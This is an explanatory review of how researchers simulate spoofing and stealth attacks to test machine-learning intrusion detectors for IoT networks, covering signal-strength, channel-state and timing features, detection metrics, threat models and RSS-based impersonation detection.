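# Simulated spoofing and stealth attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors for IoT networks

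## What does a learned intrusion detector for an IoT network measure?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of sensors, appliances and machines that exchange data over a network, often by low-power radio. An intrusion detector is software that monitors such a network and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Many recent detectors learn to recognize attacks from data instead of following rules written by an engineer, and researchers test them by simulating attackers. A spoofing attacker impersonates a device or passes off false readings as genuine, while a stealth attacker keeps its changes small enough to avoid triggering an alarm. Understanding the test results requires knowing what a detector measures and how testers count its mistakes.

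A small IoT network might have a dozen temperature and motion sensors, a gateway and a server. The sensors send short radio messages to the gateway, which passes them on to the server. The server stores the readings and sends commands back. Kumar and Jerlin (2026), in *Intelligent defense at the edge*, divide larger networks similarly, into devices, edge gateways, the network between them and the cloud. The devices have little memory, processing power or battery to spare, so the detector often runs on the gateway or on a separate computer that monitors the traffic. An IoT device does a few things and repeats them, as Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop*, which makes detection easier than it would be in an office full of laptops.

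### Radio, timing and traffic

The simplest radio measurement is the received signal strength indicator (RSSI), a receiver's reading of how strong a transmission is. It is usually given in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. Ordinary readings are negative, and because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 10 means a tenth of the power. *Learning to Detect Anomalous Wireless Links in IoT Networks* (Cerar, Yetgin and colleagues, 2020) shows a link on an outdoor test network in Slovenia that held at about −70 dBm until February 2013, then fell to about −90, a hundredth of the power, because of a broken radio chip. Signal strength changes for many harmless reasons, and a detector that uses it has to tolerate those changes.

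A recording of RSSI is a list of numbers. *Resource-aware Time Series Imaging Classification for Wireless Link Layer Anomalies* (2021) describes the Rutgers recordings, a public dataset that Cerar and colleagues used. In these recordings, a node sends a packet every 100 milliseconds for 30 seconds, which gives 300 readings per link.

Signal strength helps detect impersonators because it depends on the transmitter's location. An attacker can easily copy the hardware address in a device's messages, but doing so doesn't put the attacker's radio where the device is. *Smoothing and Learning for Movement-Robust RSS-Based Spoofing Detection* (Mir, 2026) uses measurements from four receivers with four antennas each, so every transmission yields 16 strength readings that serve as a rough fingerprint of its origin.

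Channel state information (CSI) provides a more detailed fingerprint than RSSI. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and CSI describes how the radio path altered the signal on each. Guo, Zhang and Hong (2025), in *Practical Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Scenarios*, estimate CSI on 52 subcarriers for each packet, whereas an RSSI reading is a single number. In their example, two measurements taken a quarter of a centimetre apart look almost the same, while one taken half a metre away looks clearly different. But people walking past also change the channel, even when the device stays still.

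Measuring timing requires no special radio hardware. Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival or answer. Measuring one-way latency requires two synchronised clocks, while measuring a round trip requires only one. The gap between consecutive packets is even easier to measure, since the observer only has to record when each packet arrives. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) adds statistics of these gaps to four existing datasets, on the grounds that they can reveal attacks that leave little other trace. All these measurements depend on good timestamps. *A-THENA* (2026), which presents a detector built around packet spacing, notes that irregular delays or noisy clocks may require extra synchronisation.

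Traffic statistics include the number of packets, bytes, and distinct addresses and ports, and the length of a connection. Many systems compute them per flow, a run of packets with the same addresses, ports and protocol. Others use fixed time windows. *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025) describes a system that derives 115 such numbers over windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. Detectors often combine different kinds of data. For a network of heating and ventilation controllers, Manzella and Hastings (2026), in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, gave their detectors the number of packets in the last second, the time since the previous packet, the number of recent commands to change a setting, and the change between successive values of the same reading.

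### From measurements to a score

A detector usually combines its input numbers into a single score, which it compares with a threshold. Korkmaz and colleagues give a good example because they describe every step. They monitored a single Raspberry Pi (a cheap, small computer) with a motion sensor attached. Each minute, their software produced 29 counts of packets, bytes and flows, sorted by direction and protocol. For each count, it computed the sum, mean, standard deviation and net change over the last four minutes, giving 116 numbers in total.

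An algorithm grouped 345 such windows of harmless traffic into six clusters of normal behaviour. One score is a new window's distance from the nearest cluster centre, divided by a limit that 99% of the harmless windows fell within. Two more scores, scaled similarly, cover traffic volume and the counts for particular protocols. The largest of the three is the final score, and anything above 1.0 counts as abnormal. The system raises an alarm only after three abnormal windows in a row, so that a brief fluctuation doesn't trigger one.

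That detector learned from harmless traffic alone. A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". A random forest, for instance, trains many decision trees and combines their votes. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. Such classifiers can be very good at detecting the attacks they were trained on. But labelling takes a lot of work, and as Cerar and colleagues observe, a training set covers only the kinds of problem that someone included in it.

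An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so in principle it can catch previously unseen attacks. Komal and Li (2026), in *Intrusion Detection in the Internet of Things*, report the usual complaint that this approach raises too many false alarms. Four methods appear repeatedly in the tests.

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. After training on normal data, the network rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (2026) describes an autoencoder that reduces 36 traffic features to 16 numbers. It flags traffic whose error is above the level that 95% of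 normal cases stay under, so in theory it flags 5% of harmless traffic. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the same 95% rule.

A *one-class SVM* draws a boundary around normal data and treats anything outside it as abnormal. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes one parameter as corresponding to the probability that a new but normal point falls outside the boundary. It also notes that the method is sensitive to outliers in the training data.

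An *isolation forest* builds many trees, each of which splits the data at random until every point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, so a low average number of splits across the trees marks a likely anomaly, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

*Local outlier factor* compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. A point in a much sparser area than its neighbours gets a high score.

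### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a tester runs the same detector at three thresholds on 1,000 windows of traffic, 100 with an attack and 900 harmless. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 135 | 765 | 97% | 15% | 42% | 0.58 |
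| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.77 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 70% | 1% | 89% | 0.78 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 90 of 100 at the middle threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 45 of 900. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 90 of the 135 windows flagged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

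F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are.

In the table, a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A threshold can avoid both errors only if the scores of attacks and harmless windows do not overlap. F1 does little to help choose a threshold, because the middle and high thresholds have almost the same F1 even though the high one misses three times as many attacks. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the system of Korkmaz and colleagues, an alarm cuts the device off the network in about a third of a second and revokes its certificate, so a false alarm stops a working sensor from reporting.

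Testers can compare detectors without picking a threshold by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and taking the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On data from one device in one session, the Raspberry Pi detector reached an AUC of 0.9964. At the threshold it actually used, it flagged 115 of 118 attack windows (97.46%) and 4 of 137 harmless ones (2.92%). All three misses came in the first window after an attack began, when most of the four-minute record was still normal.

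The trade-off also appears between detectors. Mir tested six supervised classifiers on 725 attack sequences and 954 harmless ones. The SVM caught 89.9% of the attacks and flagged 1.9% of the harmless sequences, while the random forest caught 93.2% and flagged 4.2%. The random forest therefore caught about 24 more attacks but raised about 22 more false alarms. The F1 scores, 0.935 for the SVM and 0.938 for the random forest, are too close to show this difference.

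Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, can be misleading when most of the test cases are attacks. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for an autoencoder on CICIoT2023, a public dataset with 33 attacks on a network of 105 devices. About four fifths of the test cases were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored about 80%. The autoencoder also flagged 349,629 of the 999,944 harmless cases, or 35%.

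Real networks have the opposite mix, which lowers precision. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, gives the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack per hundred harmless cases, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. By the same arithmetic, the Raspberry Pi detector would wrongly flag about three windows for each one it flags correctly, although the rule of three windows in a row should remove some of these errors.

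Averages over attack types can also mislead. Manzella and Hastings trained several anomaly detectors on the same normal traffic and tested them on six attacks. The one-class SVM had an average F1 of 0.864, local outlier factor 0.824 and the isolation forest 0.394. The isolation forest caught fewer than one in 200 of the packets in two flooding attacks, but it had the highest F1 of any detector on tampering with settings (0.883) and on replayed sensor values (0.727). Manzella and Hastings also tuned every model on one of the six attacks, a sudden false reading, which inflates the results on that attack. It also means that detectors supposed to learn only from normal traffic were shaped by some knowledge of attacks.

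A well-chosen threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks*, studied this problem in a different task, detecting physical events with sensors. In their simulation of 200 nodes over 24 hours, background noise power rose and fell by a factor of 16 every hour. Their method, which combines frequency filtering with a threshold that follows the noise, gave no false triggers, while the worst competing method gave 13.4 million. Each false trigger uses energy and radio time on battery-powered nodes.

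### Why testers simulate attacks

To calculate any of these figures, a tester must know when each attack began and ended, and data from working networks rarely includes this. Attacks are a tiny part of ordinary traffic. Labelling them is slow, and Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts can struggle to say which traffic was malicious. Network owners hesitate to share recordings that contain private data. Staging an attack on a live network could shut down the heating in an occupied building or cause worse harm. Manzella and Hastings found a public dataset of attacks on building controls whose largest file held over 45 million entries, but nobody had labelled the individual packets, so they simulated a building instead.

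The easiest way to simulate an attack is to alter recorded data. The tester takes a real recording, inserts a change at a known place (an injected anomaly), and checks whether the detector flags it. Cerar and colleagues injected faults into a third of 2,123 recorded links. Mir mixed recorded transmissions from two locations to imitate an impersonator. This method gives the tester exact control over the size, timing and number of changes against a real background. But it doesn't show how the network would react to an attack, such as by retransmitting, slowing down or rerouting traffic.

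A network simulator supplies those reactions by simulating the devices and the messages between them. The tester controls the layout, the traffic and the attacker, and can rerun a test with one setting changed. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) used Cooja, a simulator for sensor networks, to run three types of attack on the same 24-node health network for five hours; larger networks required much more computation. Manzella and Hastings simulated a building with a controller, four ventilation and cooling units and an attacker, with temperatures that drift as they would in real rooms. Their simulator can cover a minute of building time in one second, though attacks run at normal speed to keep their timing realistic. Every malicious packet came from the attacker's one address, so the tester had to hide addresses from the detectors, which could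 otherwise have recognized the attacks by address alone.

The third option is to stage attacks on a physical testbed, a set of real devices on a network that the tester owns. *REAL-IoT* (2025) describes a small testbed built to run repeatable flooding and address-spoofing attacks and to label the resulting traffic from a known record of events. Korkmaz and colleagues ran eight attack types at three intensities, two minutes each, with pauses between them so that the after-effects of one would not affect the next. The tester chooses the devices and controls the attack schedule, while the hardware and the radio produce delays and noise without anyone having to model them. Goldschmidt and Chudá consider physical set-ups generally more realistic than virtual ones, but add that the difference may be minor.

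## How do spoofing and stealth attacks differ?

A spoofing attack forges a network address, a radio identity, a signal or a sensor reading. A stealth attack keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold. An attack can fit one of these definitions, both or neither.

Someone who tampers with a smart electricity meter so that it reports slightly low readings is carrying out both a spoofing attack and a stealth attack. Every reading is false, and household consumption varies so much that a small change is hard to notice. Bhattacharjee and Das, in *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications*, report that classical statistical detectors become ineffective when the average change is smaller than the data's standard deviation.

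*Autonomous cyber-physical security middleware for IoT* describes a simulated spoofing attack with no stealth, in which a compromised node kept sending invalid authentication messages. The anomaly score rose from under 0.25 to over 0.75, and the system blocked 415 malicious events and isolated the node.

An attack can be stealthy without spoofing. Al Agha and Tajeddine (2026), in *Benchmarking Dataset for Presence-Only Passive Reconnaissance in Wireless Smart-Grid Communications*, simulate an eavesdropper who only receives signals and forges nothing. A person standing near a radio link with equipment still absorbs and scatters some of the signal, but the simulated changes are small enough to resemble ordinary fading.

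A plain flood of packets is neither a spoofing attack nor a stealth attack, because it requires no false identity and, at high rates, sharply raises the traffic counts. In one of the attacks that Korkmaz and colleagues staged on their Raspberry Pi, the attacking computer sent the device a stream of packets. They also ran this attack at a hundredth of the top rate, where it would be much less conspicuous.

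Whether an attack is stealthy also depends on the detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a timing attack that usually got past a monitor of packet spacing. A check for clock drift caught more of it as the timing shift grew. The same measure of normal variation set both the attack's size limit and the spacing monitor's threshold, so the paper calls the high evasion rate against that monitor "partly structural".

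### Loose use of both words

*Spoofing Attack Detection in the Physical Layer with Robustness to User Movement* (Romero, Ha and Gerstoft, 2023) describes a spoofing attacker as one who impersonates a legitimate user. *Cyberscurity Threats and Defense Mechanisms in IoT network* (2026) also counts forged sensor readings as spoofing. Other papers apply the term to attacks that involve no impersonation. In *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025), the attackers are anchors, radio nodes at known positions that help to locate another device, and they spoof by reporting false distances. In *Geo-spatial Location Spoofing Detection for Internet of Things* (2016), a device can falsify its own location by delaying its reply, which makes it seem farther away.

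*Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (2025) evaluates "EMI spoofing" (EMI is electromagnetic interference) and "node impersonation" as separate attacks. A detection rate for "spoofing" therefore means little without knowing what the attacker forged. A detector that recognizes devices by signal strength might catch an impersonator in the wrong place, but there is no particular reason to expect it to catch a genuine device that reports a false distance.

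The meaning of "stealthy" varies just as much. *Quantum-aware secure blockchain intrusion detection system for industrial IoT networks* defines stealth by the probability that the detector labels an altered sample as normal, given a limit on the size of the change. In *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework for False Data Injection*, an attack is stealthy if it preserves the statistics of normal readings, such as their mean and range. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* uses the word for changes that begin gradually.

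Only the probability definition involves a detector. The other definitions describe how the tester built the attack, which a detector may still catch. For example, a detector could catch false temperature readings with a normal mean and range if they disagree with readings from a sensor in the next room.

### Attacks on the signal and on the algorithm

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a different distinction, between spoofing and adversarial attacks. Their paper, *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View*, reviews over 200 publications on systems that use radio or sound waves to sense their surroundings, such as car radar. They define spoofing as creating a false signal that the system accepts as genuine, such as an echo that makes a car radar misjudge a distance. An adversarial attack subtly changes a signal so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. They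 write that spoofing mainly targets the physical and signal layers, while adversarial attacks target the algorithm.

The distinction affects the choice of defence. Retraining the model may help against an adversarial attack, but it will do much less against a false echo that looks like a real one. To detect that, the system needs other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor. The categories overlap in practice, however. Geng and colleagues describe an attack that transmits interference to imitate ordinary gaps in CSI and so confuse a system that recognizes human activity from Wi-Fi. They class the attack as adversarial, although it also relies on a deceptive signal.

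*Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) studies both types of attack on LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology. Its rogue signals imitate the statistical distribution of signals from legitimate devices. Separately, it adds small perturbations to mislead the neural networks that identify devices and detect rogue signals.

An adversarial attack isn't necessarily a stealth attack, because it can make the detector wrongly report an attack and raise an alarm. According to *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, altered inputs can cause wrong predictions or false alarms without the attacker having to break any authentication.

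### What a threat model specifies

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge of the detector, access to the system, and limits on what they may change. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) sets out all four for its detector of false readings from medical sensors.

Their attacker has one of two goals. A covert attack suppresses a real alarm by keeping readings below the hospital's alert thresholds. A disruptive attack creates false alarms until staff stop trusting the monitor. The covert attack resembles a stealth attack, but it suppresses the patient monitor's alarm, not the intrusion detector's. An intrusion detector could catch a falsified heart rate that looks healthy to a nurse, and it could miss one that sets off the bedside alarm if the false values look like a real emergency.

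Researchers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, a grey-box attacker knows only the structure, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Hasan and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, but their attacker knows only the plausible range of each vital sign, and they don't mention submitting inputs. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue that a wireless attacker cannot query the target's classifier and has to infer its behaviour by listening to the channel. "Black-box" can therefore describe an attacker who can make many attempts and see the results or one who cannot, and the two lead to very different tests.

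A white-box test shows how a detector performs in the worst case. If the attack succeeds, the detector has a weakness, but a real attacker may never learn enough to exploit it. *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* gives some idea of how much tailoring an attack to the detector helps the attacker. Its detector caught 78.6% of attacks made with a standard one-step method and 68.3% of attacks designed specifically to evade it. An attack counted as successful only if it went undetected for ten consecutive time steps, or one second.

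Whether an attacker could carry out a simulated attack depends on their access. An intruder who controls a gateway could alter readings much as a tester alters recorded data. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that an outsider with a radio cannot, because they can only transmit signals, which affect the received data indirectly. *PHY IDS* notes that even matching a legitimate device's signal level is hard over a changing wireless channel. An outsider may therefore be unable to produce an altered RSSI value that an intruder controlling the gateway could create.

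The limit on changes is often a perturbation budget, written

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where δ is the list of changes to the detector's inputs. With p = ∞, the limit applies to the largest single change. With p = 2, it applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes ten inputs by 0.1 each, the size of the attack is 0.1 by the first measure and about 0.32 by the other, so a budget of 0.2 would allow it under one and forbid it under the other. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles* adds that the altered input must still correspond to a message that the protocol permits. Otherwise the test may reward changes that no attacker could send.

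### Four facets of false telemetry

Bhattacharjee and Das criticize researchers for testing detectors against a few fixed attacks, since a defender never knows which attack will come. They propose four facets that a tester should vary for attacks that falsify telemetry, the readings that devices send back.

The *attack type* is how the data changes. The eight types listed include additive attacks, which raise readings, and deductive attacks, which lower them. A camouflage attack raises some devices' readings and lowers others', so the overall average stays about the same. A replay attack uses old readings to hide a current emergency.

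*Strength* is the average size of the change, and *aperture* is the width of the range that the individual changes fall within. Suppose one attack takes between 100 and 300 watts off each meter reading and another takes between 190 and 210. If the values are evenly spread, both have a strength of 200 watts, but their apertures are 200 and 20 watts. The aperture affects the shape of the false data and so how easily a detector can spot it. Bhattacharjee and Das found that many published methods rarely identify compromised meters when the false margin is under 450 watts. They also want testers to calculate the damage at each strength, because a change too small to detect might also be too small to matter.

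*Scale* is the number of compromised devices or data streams. An attacker may control more of the network than the small fixed fraction that many studies assume. A handful of devices is a large fraction of a small network, and an intruder who takes over a gateway can alter the data from every device behind it. Attacks can also be cheap. In Puerto Rico in 2009 and 2010, utility insiders and maintenance staff tampered with thousands of meters using a toolkit that cost $400.

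*Strategy* is how the attacker spreads the false values over time or across devices. The attack may start abruptly, switch on and off, or grow slowly enough for each step to look like noise. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulates four routing attacks, each in a sudden, an on–off and a gradual version. If a detector catches the sudden version of an attack but misses the gradual one, the tester knows the timing made the difference.

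Bhattacharjee and Das recommend raising the scale from very small to large values to find where a defence breaks down. The full scheme would take a lot of work, though. Their six strategies and the eight types give up to 48 combinations, some of which make little sense, before the tester has chosen any strength or scale. The scheme also covers only false readings, so it leaves out an impersonator who copies a device's address but sends truthful data.

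### Tests that include both

There seems to be no published study that simulates a spoofing attack and a stealth attack side by side on both signal strength and latency. The pairing is not a standard test. The closest study in design is that of Hasan and colleagues, who inject one change that they link to spoofing and another that they call stealthy, but into vital signs. They set the size of each change relative to the standard deviation of the clean signal:

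| Change | Attack it represents | Lowest severity | Highest severity | Readings affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Replay or sensor spoofing | Random, typically 0.5 | Random, typically 4 | 1 |
| Stuck value | Old or frozen data | Value from 0 to 1 | Value from 0 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Drift | Stealthy ramp | Rises to 1 | Rises to 4 | 10 to 20 |
| Offset | False calibration | 0.5 to 1 | 4 to 8 | 10 to 20 |

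At the lowest severity, their detector caught 73.3% of attacks on intensive-care data, averaged over the four types. TranAD, the best competing neural network, caught 65.6%, and an isolation forest caught 39.9%. Their detector beat TranAD by 7.1 percentage points on spikes and 8.1 on drifts. Some of the spikes it missed barely changed the readings. Spike sizes follow a bell curve, so about 38% of the weakest spikes would change a reading by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The detector had also trained on labelled examples of the same four attack types, and an attacker in a hospital could use other types.

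Hasan and colleagues don't score covert and disruptive attacks separately, so their results don't show how well the detector handles covert ones. It may miss some of them, because a final filter cancels any alarm if all the readings lie within plausible limits and none has changed too quickly, and a slow drift can meet both conditions. Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker without real-time knowledge of the patient could not meet both and still deceive staff. They also report that the filter has almost no effect on recall, which was 88.4% without it and 88.6% with it. But a filter that only removes alarms cannot raise recall, so those two figures must come from different runs.

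Al Agha and Tajeddine come closest in the measurements they use. Their simulated smart grid has 12 nodes and produces one set of values per second. An eavesdropper's presence weakens the signal and makes it less steady, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. More packets then fail, and resending them increases latency. Signal strength and latency therefore change together, as they would on a real link. Editing them separately could create combinations that never occur. In their baseline tests, the link technology affected how easily a detector could find the eavesdropper. They describe the data as a controlled synthetic benchmark that they did not calibrate against field measurements.

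## How is an impersonating device simulated?

A tester can simulate an impersonating device without attacking a network. The tester records a transmitter in two places, mixes the recordings and labels every message with the same identity. A good detector should flag the mixture, because one device cannot be in two places at once.

### Signal strength as evidence of location

Suppose two receivers measure a sensor's transmissions at −50 and −70 dBm. An attacker in another room copies the sensor's hardware address, but the same receivers measure its transmissions at −65 and −55 dBm. Changing the attacker's transmit power would shift both readings equally, so its signal would still be 10 dB weaker at the first receiver than at the second, while the sensor's is 20 dB stronger. A single receiver cannot measure this difference, so these detectors usually combine several.

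In open conditions, signal strength indicates distance fairly well. *Low-Cost Device-Free Material and Obstruction Identification in IoT Systems* (2026) reports average Bluetooth readings of about −55 dBm at one metre and −87 dBm at five, or roughly 8 dB lost per metre, with individual readings scattered around each average. Indoors, reflections from walls and furniture can obscure this pattern. *Spoofing Detection in the Physical Layer with Graph Neural Networks* (Ha and Romero, 2024) plots readings along a line through a building. Positions 24 and 29 differ by about 24 dB, a factor of 250 in power, while positions 16 and 40 differ by less than 5 dB, though they are farther apart. Methods that estimate a transmitter's position from such readings are typically off by about 10 metres indoors, so they would miss an attacker in the next room.

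A detector only has to judge whether two frames (single radio transmissions) came from the same place, not where that place is. Older detectors sorted the readings into clusters and raised an alarm when one identity produced more than one cluster. This causes a false alarm when the legitimate user carries the device across the room, because that also produces several clusters.

Romero and colleagues address this by checking the order of the changes. Frames that come from places A, B, C and D in turn probably come from one moving user, while frames that alternate between A and B probably come from two transmitters. This method requires frames to arrive quickly relative to the user's movement. If a user could cross the building between one frame and the next, the order would not distinguish one moving user from two transmitters.

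### From frames to a score

Romero and colleagues recorded their data indoors at the University of California, San Diego. They placed a transmitter at 52 locations along four parallel lines and took 16 RSS readings per frame, one at each receiving antenna. Each reading averages only 16 samples of the signal, so that a moving transmitter hardly changes position during the measurement. Such a short average is noisy, so two frames from the same location don't match exactly.

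A neural network called the position-change detector compares two frames and scores whether they came from the same place. In half of its training pairs, both frames come from the same location, and in the other half they come from different locations. Whoever sets up the system has to know which recordings share a location but doesn't have to measure coordinates. The network scores each pair in both orders and averages the results, since swapping the frames shouldn't change the answer.

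The next step is to build a graph with one point per frame and a link between every two frames that the network classified as coming from the same place. If every classification were correct, the graph would consist of separate groups, one per place. But classifications can conflict. For example, the network may match frame 1 with frame 2 and frame 2 with frame 3, but not frame 1 with frame 3. Romero and colleagues therefore use the Louvain method, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them. They call each group a region, although it need not correspond to a neat area of floor. Replacing each frame with the number of its region gives a region sequence, such as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3.

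The test statistic measures how often the sequence returns to a region that it recently left. With the frames numbered from 0 to J − 1, it is

T = w[3] + w[4] + … + w[J − 1].

w[j] is 1/d, where d is the number of different regions that appear between frame j and the previous frame from the same region. If d is 0, or if frame j is the first from its region, w[j] is 0.

For the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the sum starts at the fourth frame, which is from region 2. Only region 1 appears between this frame and the previous one from region 2, so d = 1 and the frame adds 1. The fifth and sixth frames each add 1 in the same way, for a score of 3. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 scores 0 because no other region appears between the frames.

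| Region sequence | Possible cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | One transmitter that stays still | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | One transmitter that moves steadily | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | One transmitter that turns round | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | Two transmitters that stay still | 3 |

The weights matter more in longer sequences. A user who walked through 49 regions and back in 97 frames would score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/48, or about 4.5. Two fixed transmitters that took turns at random for 97 frames would score about 47. A threshold between these values would allow for a lot of walking. It would be less reliable if something switched the signal back and forth, such as a door that kept opening and closing, because the sequence would keep returning to the same two regions.

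To test the detector, Romero and colleagues simulated a user who moves along one of the four lines at a constant speed, taking each frame from the nearest recorded location. For an attack, they generated two such users and chose each frame at random from one or the other. They then varied the speed while holding the false-positive rate at 2%. Detection improved with speed up to a critical point, because faster movement breaks the frames into smaller groups, which are easier to separate. Beyond that critical speed, which depended on the frame rate, detection fell abruptly, as successive frames from one user no longer came from neighbouring places.

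Ha and Romero later replaced the Louvain method and the formula with a second neural network, which learns from labelled examples what an attack looks like in the graph. They tested it on a public Wi-Fi dataset, using 648 locations on one floor and the five access points that covered the most of them. It caught more attacks than four clustering methods at the same false-positive rates, but they didn't compare it with the Louvain version. They generated the 1,000 readings for each location by adding simulated noise to measured values, so the test includes random measurement error but not the changes people cause by walking past.

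### Five scenarios from one room

Mir uses the San Diego recordings and keeps the position-change detector and the Louvain method. One modification smooths the detector's scores over time, so that an isolated odd score has less effect. With a weighted average of neighbouring scores, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 87.0% to 92.1% after training on 10 locations, and from 90.5% to 92.5% after training on 40. The gain with 10 locations is more useful, because measuring many locations takes the most effort when installing such a system.

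The other modification replaces the fixed threshold on T with a classifier. Its inputs are six numbers that describe the region sequence: T divided by the length, the rate of region changes, the number of different regions relative to the length, the longest and the average stay in one region, and how evenly the frames are spread over the regions. Mir trained six types of classifier on sequences from five scenarios:

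- One fixed transmitter. Every frame comes from the same location.
- One moving transmitter. Each frame comes from the current location or the next one, with equal probability, and the user turns back at the last location.
- Two fixed transmitters. Each frame comes at random from one of two locations.
- One fixed and one moving transmitter, again chosen at random for each frame.
- Two moving transmitters, also chosen at random for each frame.

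The scenarios with one transmitter are harmless, and those with two are attacks. XGBoost was the best classifier overall. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It classified 94.9% of the 1,679 test sequences correctly, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

| Scenario | Test sequences | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 314 | 100% | None |
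| One moving | 640 | 94.8% | 33 false alarms |
| Two fixed | 343 | 100% | None |
| One fixed, one moving | 304 | 91.4% | 26 missed attacks |
| Two moving | 78 | 65.4% | 27 missed attacks |

XGBoost caught every attack with two fixed transmitters but missed 34.6% of those with two moving ones. Attacks with two moving transmitters were only 78 of the 725 attacks but accounted for half of the misses. If the three kinds of attack had been equally common in the test set, recall would have been about 86%, so the overall figure of 92.7% depends heavily on the mix that Mir chose. The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix, because all the false alarms came from moving users. There might be very few in a building full of fixed sensors, but in a warehouse where every device is on a trolley the rate would be closer to 5%, which is a lot if real attacks are rare.

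Two moving transmitters are hard to detect because their sequence contains few returns to count. In the extreme case, each has moved to a new region by the time it sends again. The sequence might then be 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, which scores 0, the same as a single moving user. Mir's sequences are less extreme and drift forward with small jumps back, but so do a single moving user's. Mir suggests adding features from the RSS values or from CSI, since reducing the measurements to region numbers discards most of the information in them.

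It isn't clear how much the classifier improves on the original fixed threshold, because Mir didn't run the threshold on the same sequences. Mir calls that comparison the most important next step. The gain may be small. T divided by the length was by far the most informative of the six inputs, correlating at 0.75 with the attack label, and the other five largely repeated one another. The six classifiers also had similar accuracies, between 92.7% and 94.9%.

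The smoothing and the attack scenarios rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Mir argues for the smoothing because real transmitters send bursts of tens or hundreds of frames, so neighbouring scores should agree. In the scenarios, however, the transmitter is chosen at random for every frame, so a run from one transmitter lasts only two frames on average. These sequences contain many returns, which makes the attacks easier to detect. The results don't show how well the classifier would do against two transmitters that send in long bursts. Mir wants the gain from smoothing confirmed on continuous recordings.

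All the training and test sequences come from measurements in one indoor environment, and Mir makes no claim about other buildings. The simulated user jumps between measured points, whereas a real user moves continuously and the signal changes along the way. Mir assumes that locations with consecutive numbers are next to each other, which might be false where one of the four lines ends and the next begins. The perfect scores for fixed transmitters are probably the least surprising result, since those simulations involved no movement.

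### Impostors in a simulated radio channel

A tester can simulate the radio path instead of mixing recordings. *Model-Driven Learning-Based Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Wi-Fi Devices* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors that use CSI. In its model, a receiver called Alice has just accepted a packet from a legitimate user, Bob. Alice must judge whether the next packet is also from Bob or from an attacker, Mallory, who has copied Bob's hardware address and is some distance away.

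If Bob sent both packets, the two channels should resemble each other. The model writes the new channel as

new = α × old + √(1 − α²) × random,

where α is the correlation between Bob's channel at the two moments and the random part has the same average power as the old channel. If Mallory sent the second packet, β takes the place of α, with β = ρ × α. Here ρ is the correlation between Bob's and Mallory's channels at the same moment, which depends on the distance between them. A further factor allows for a difference in average strength.

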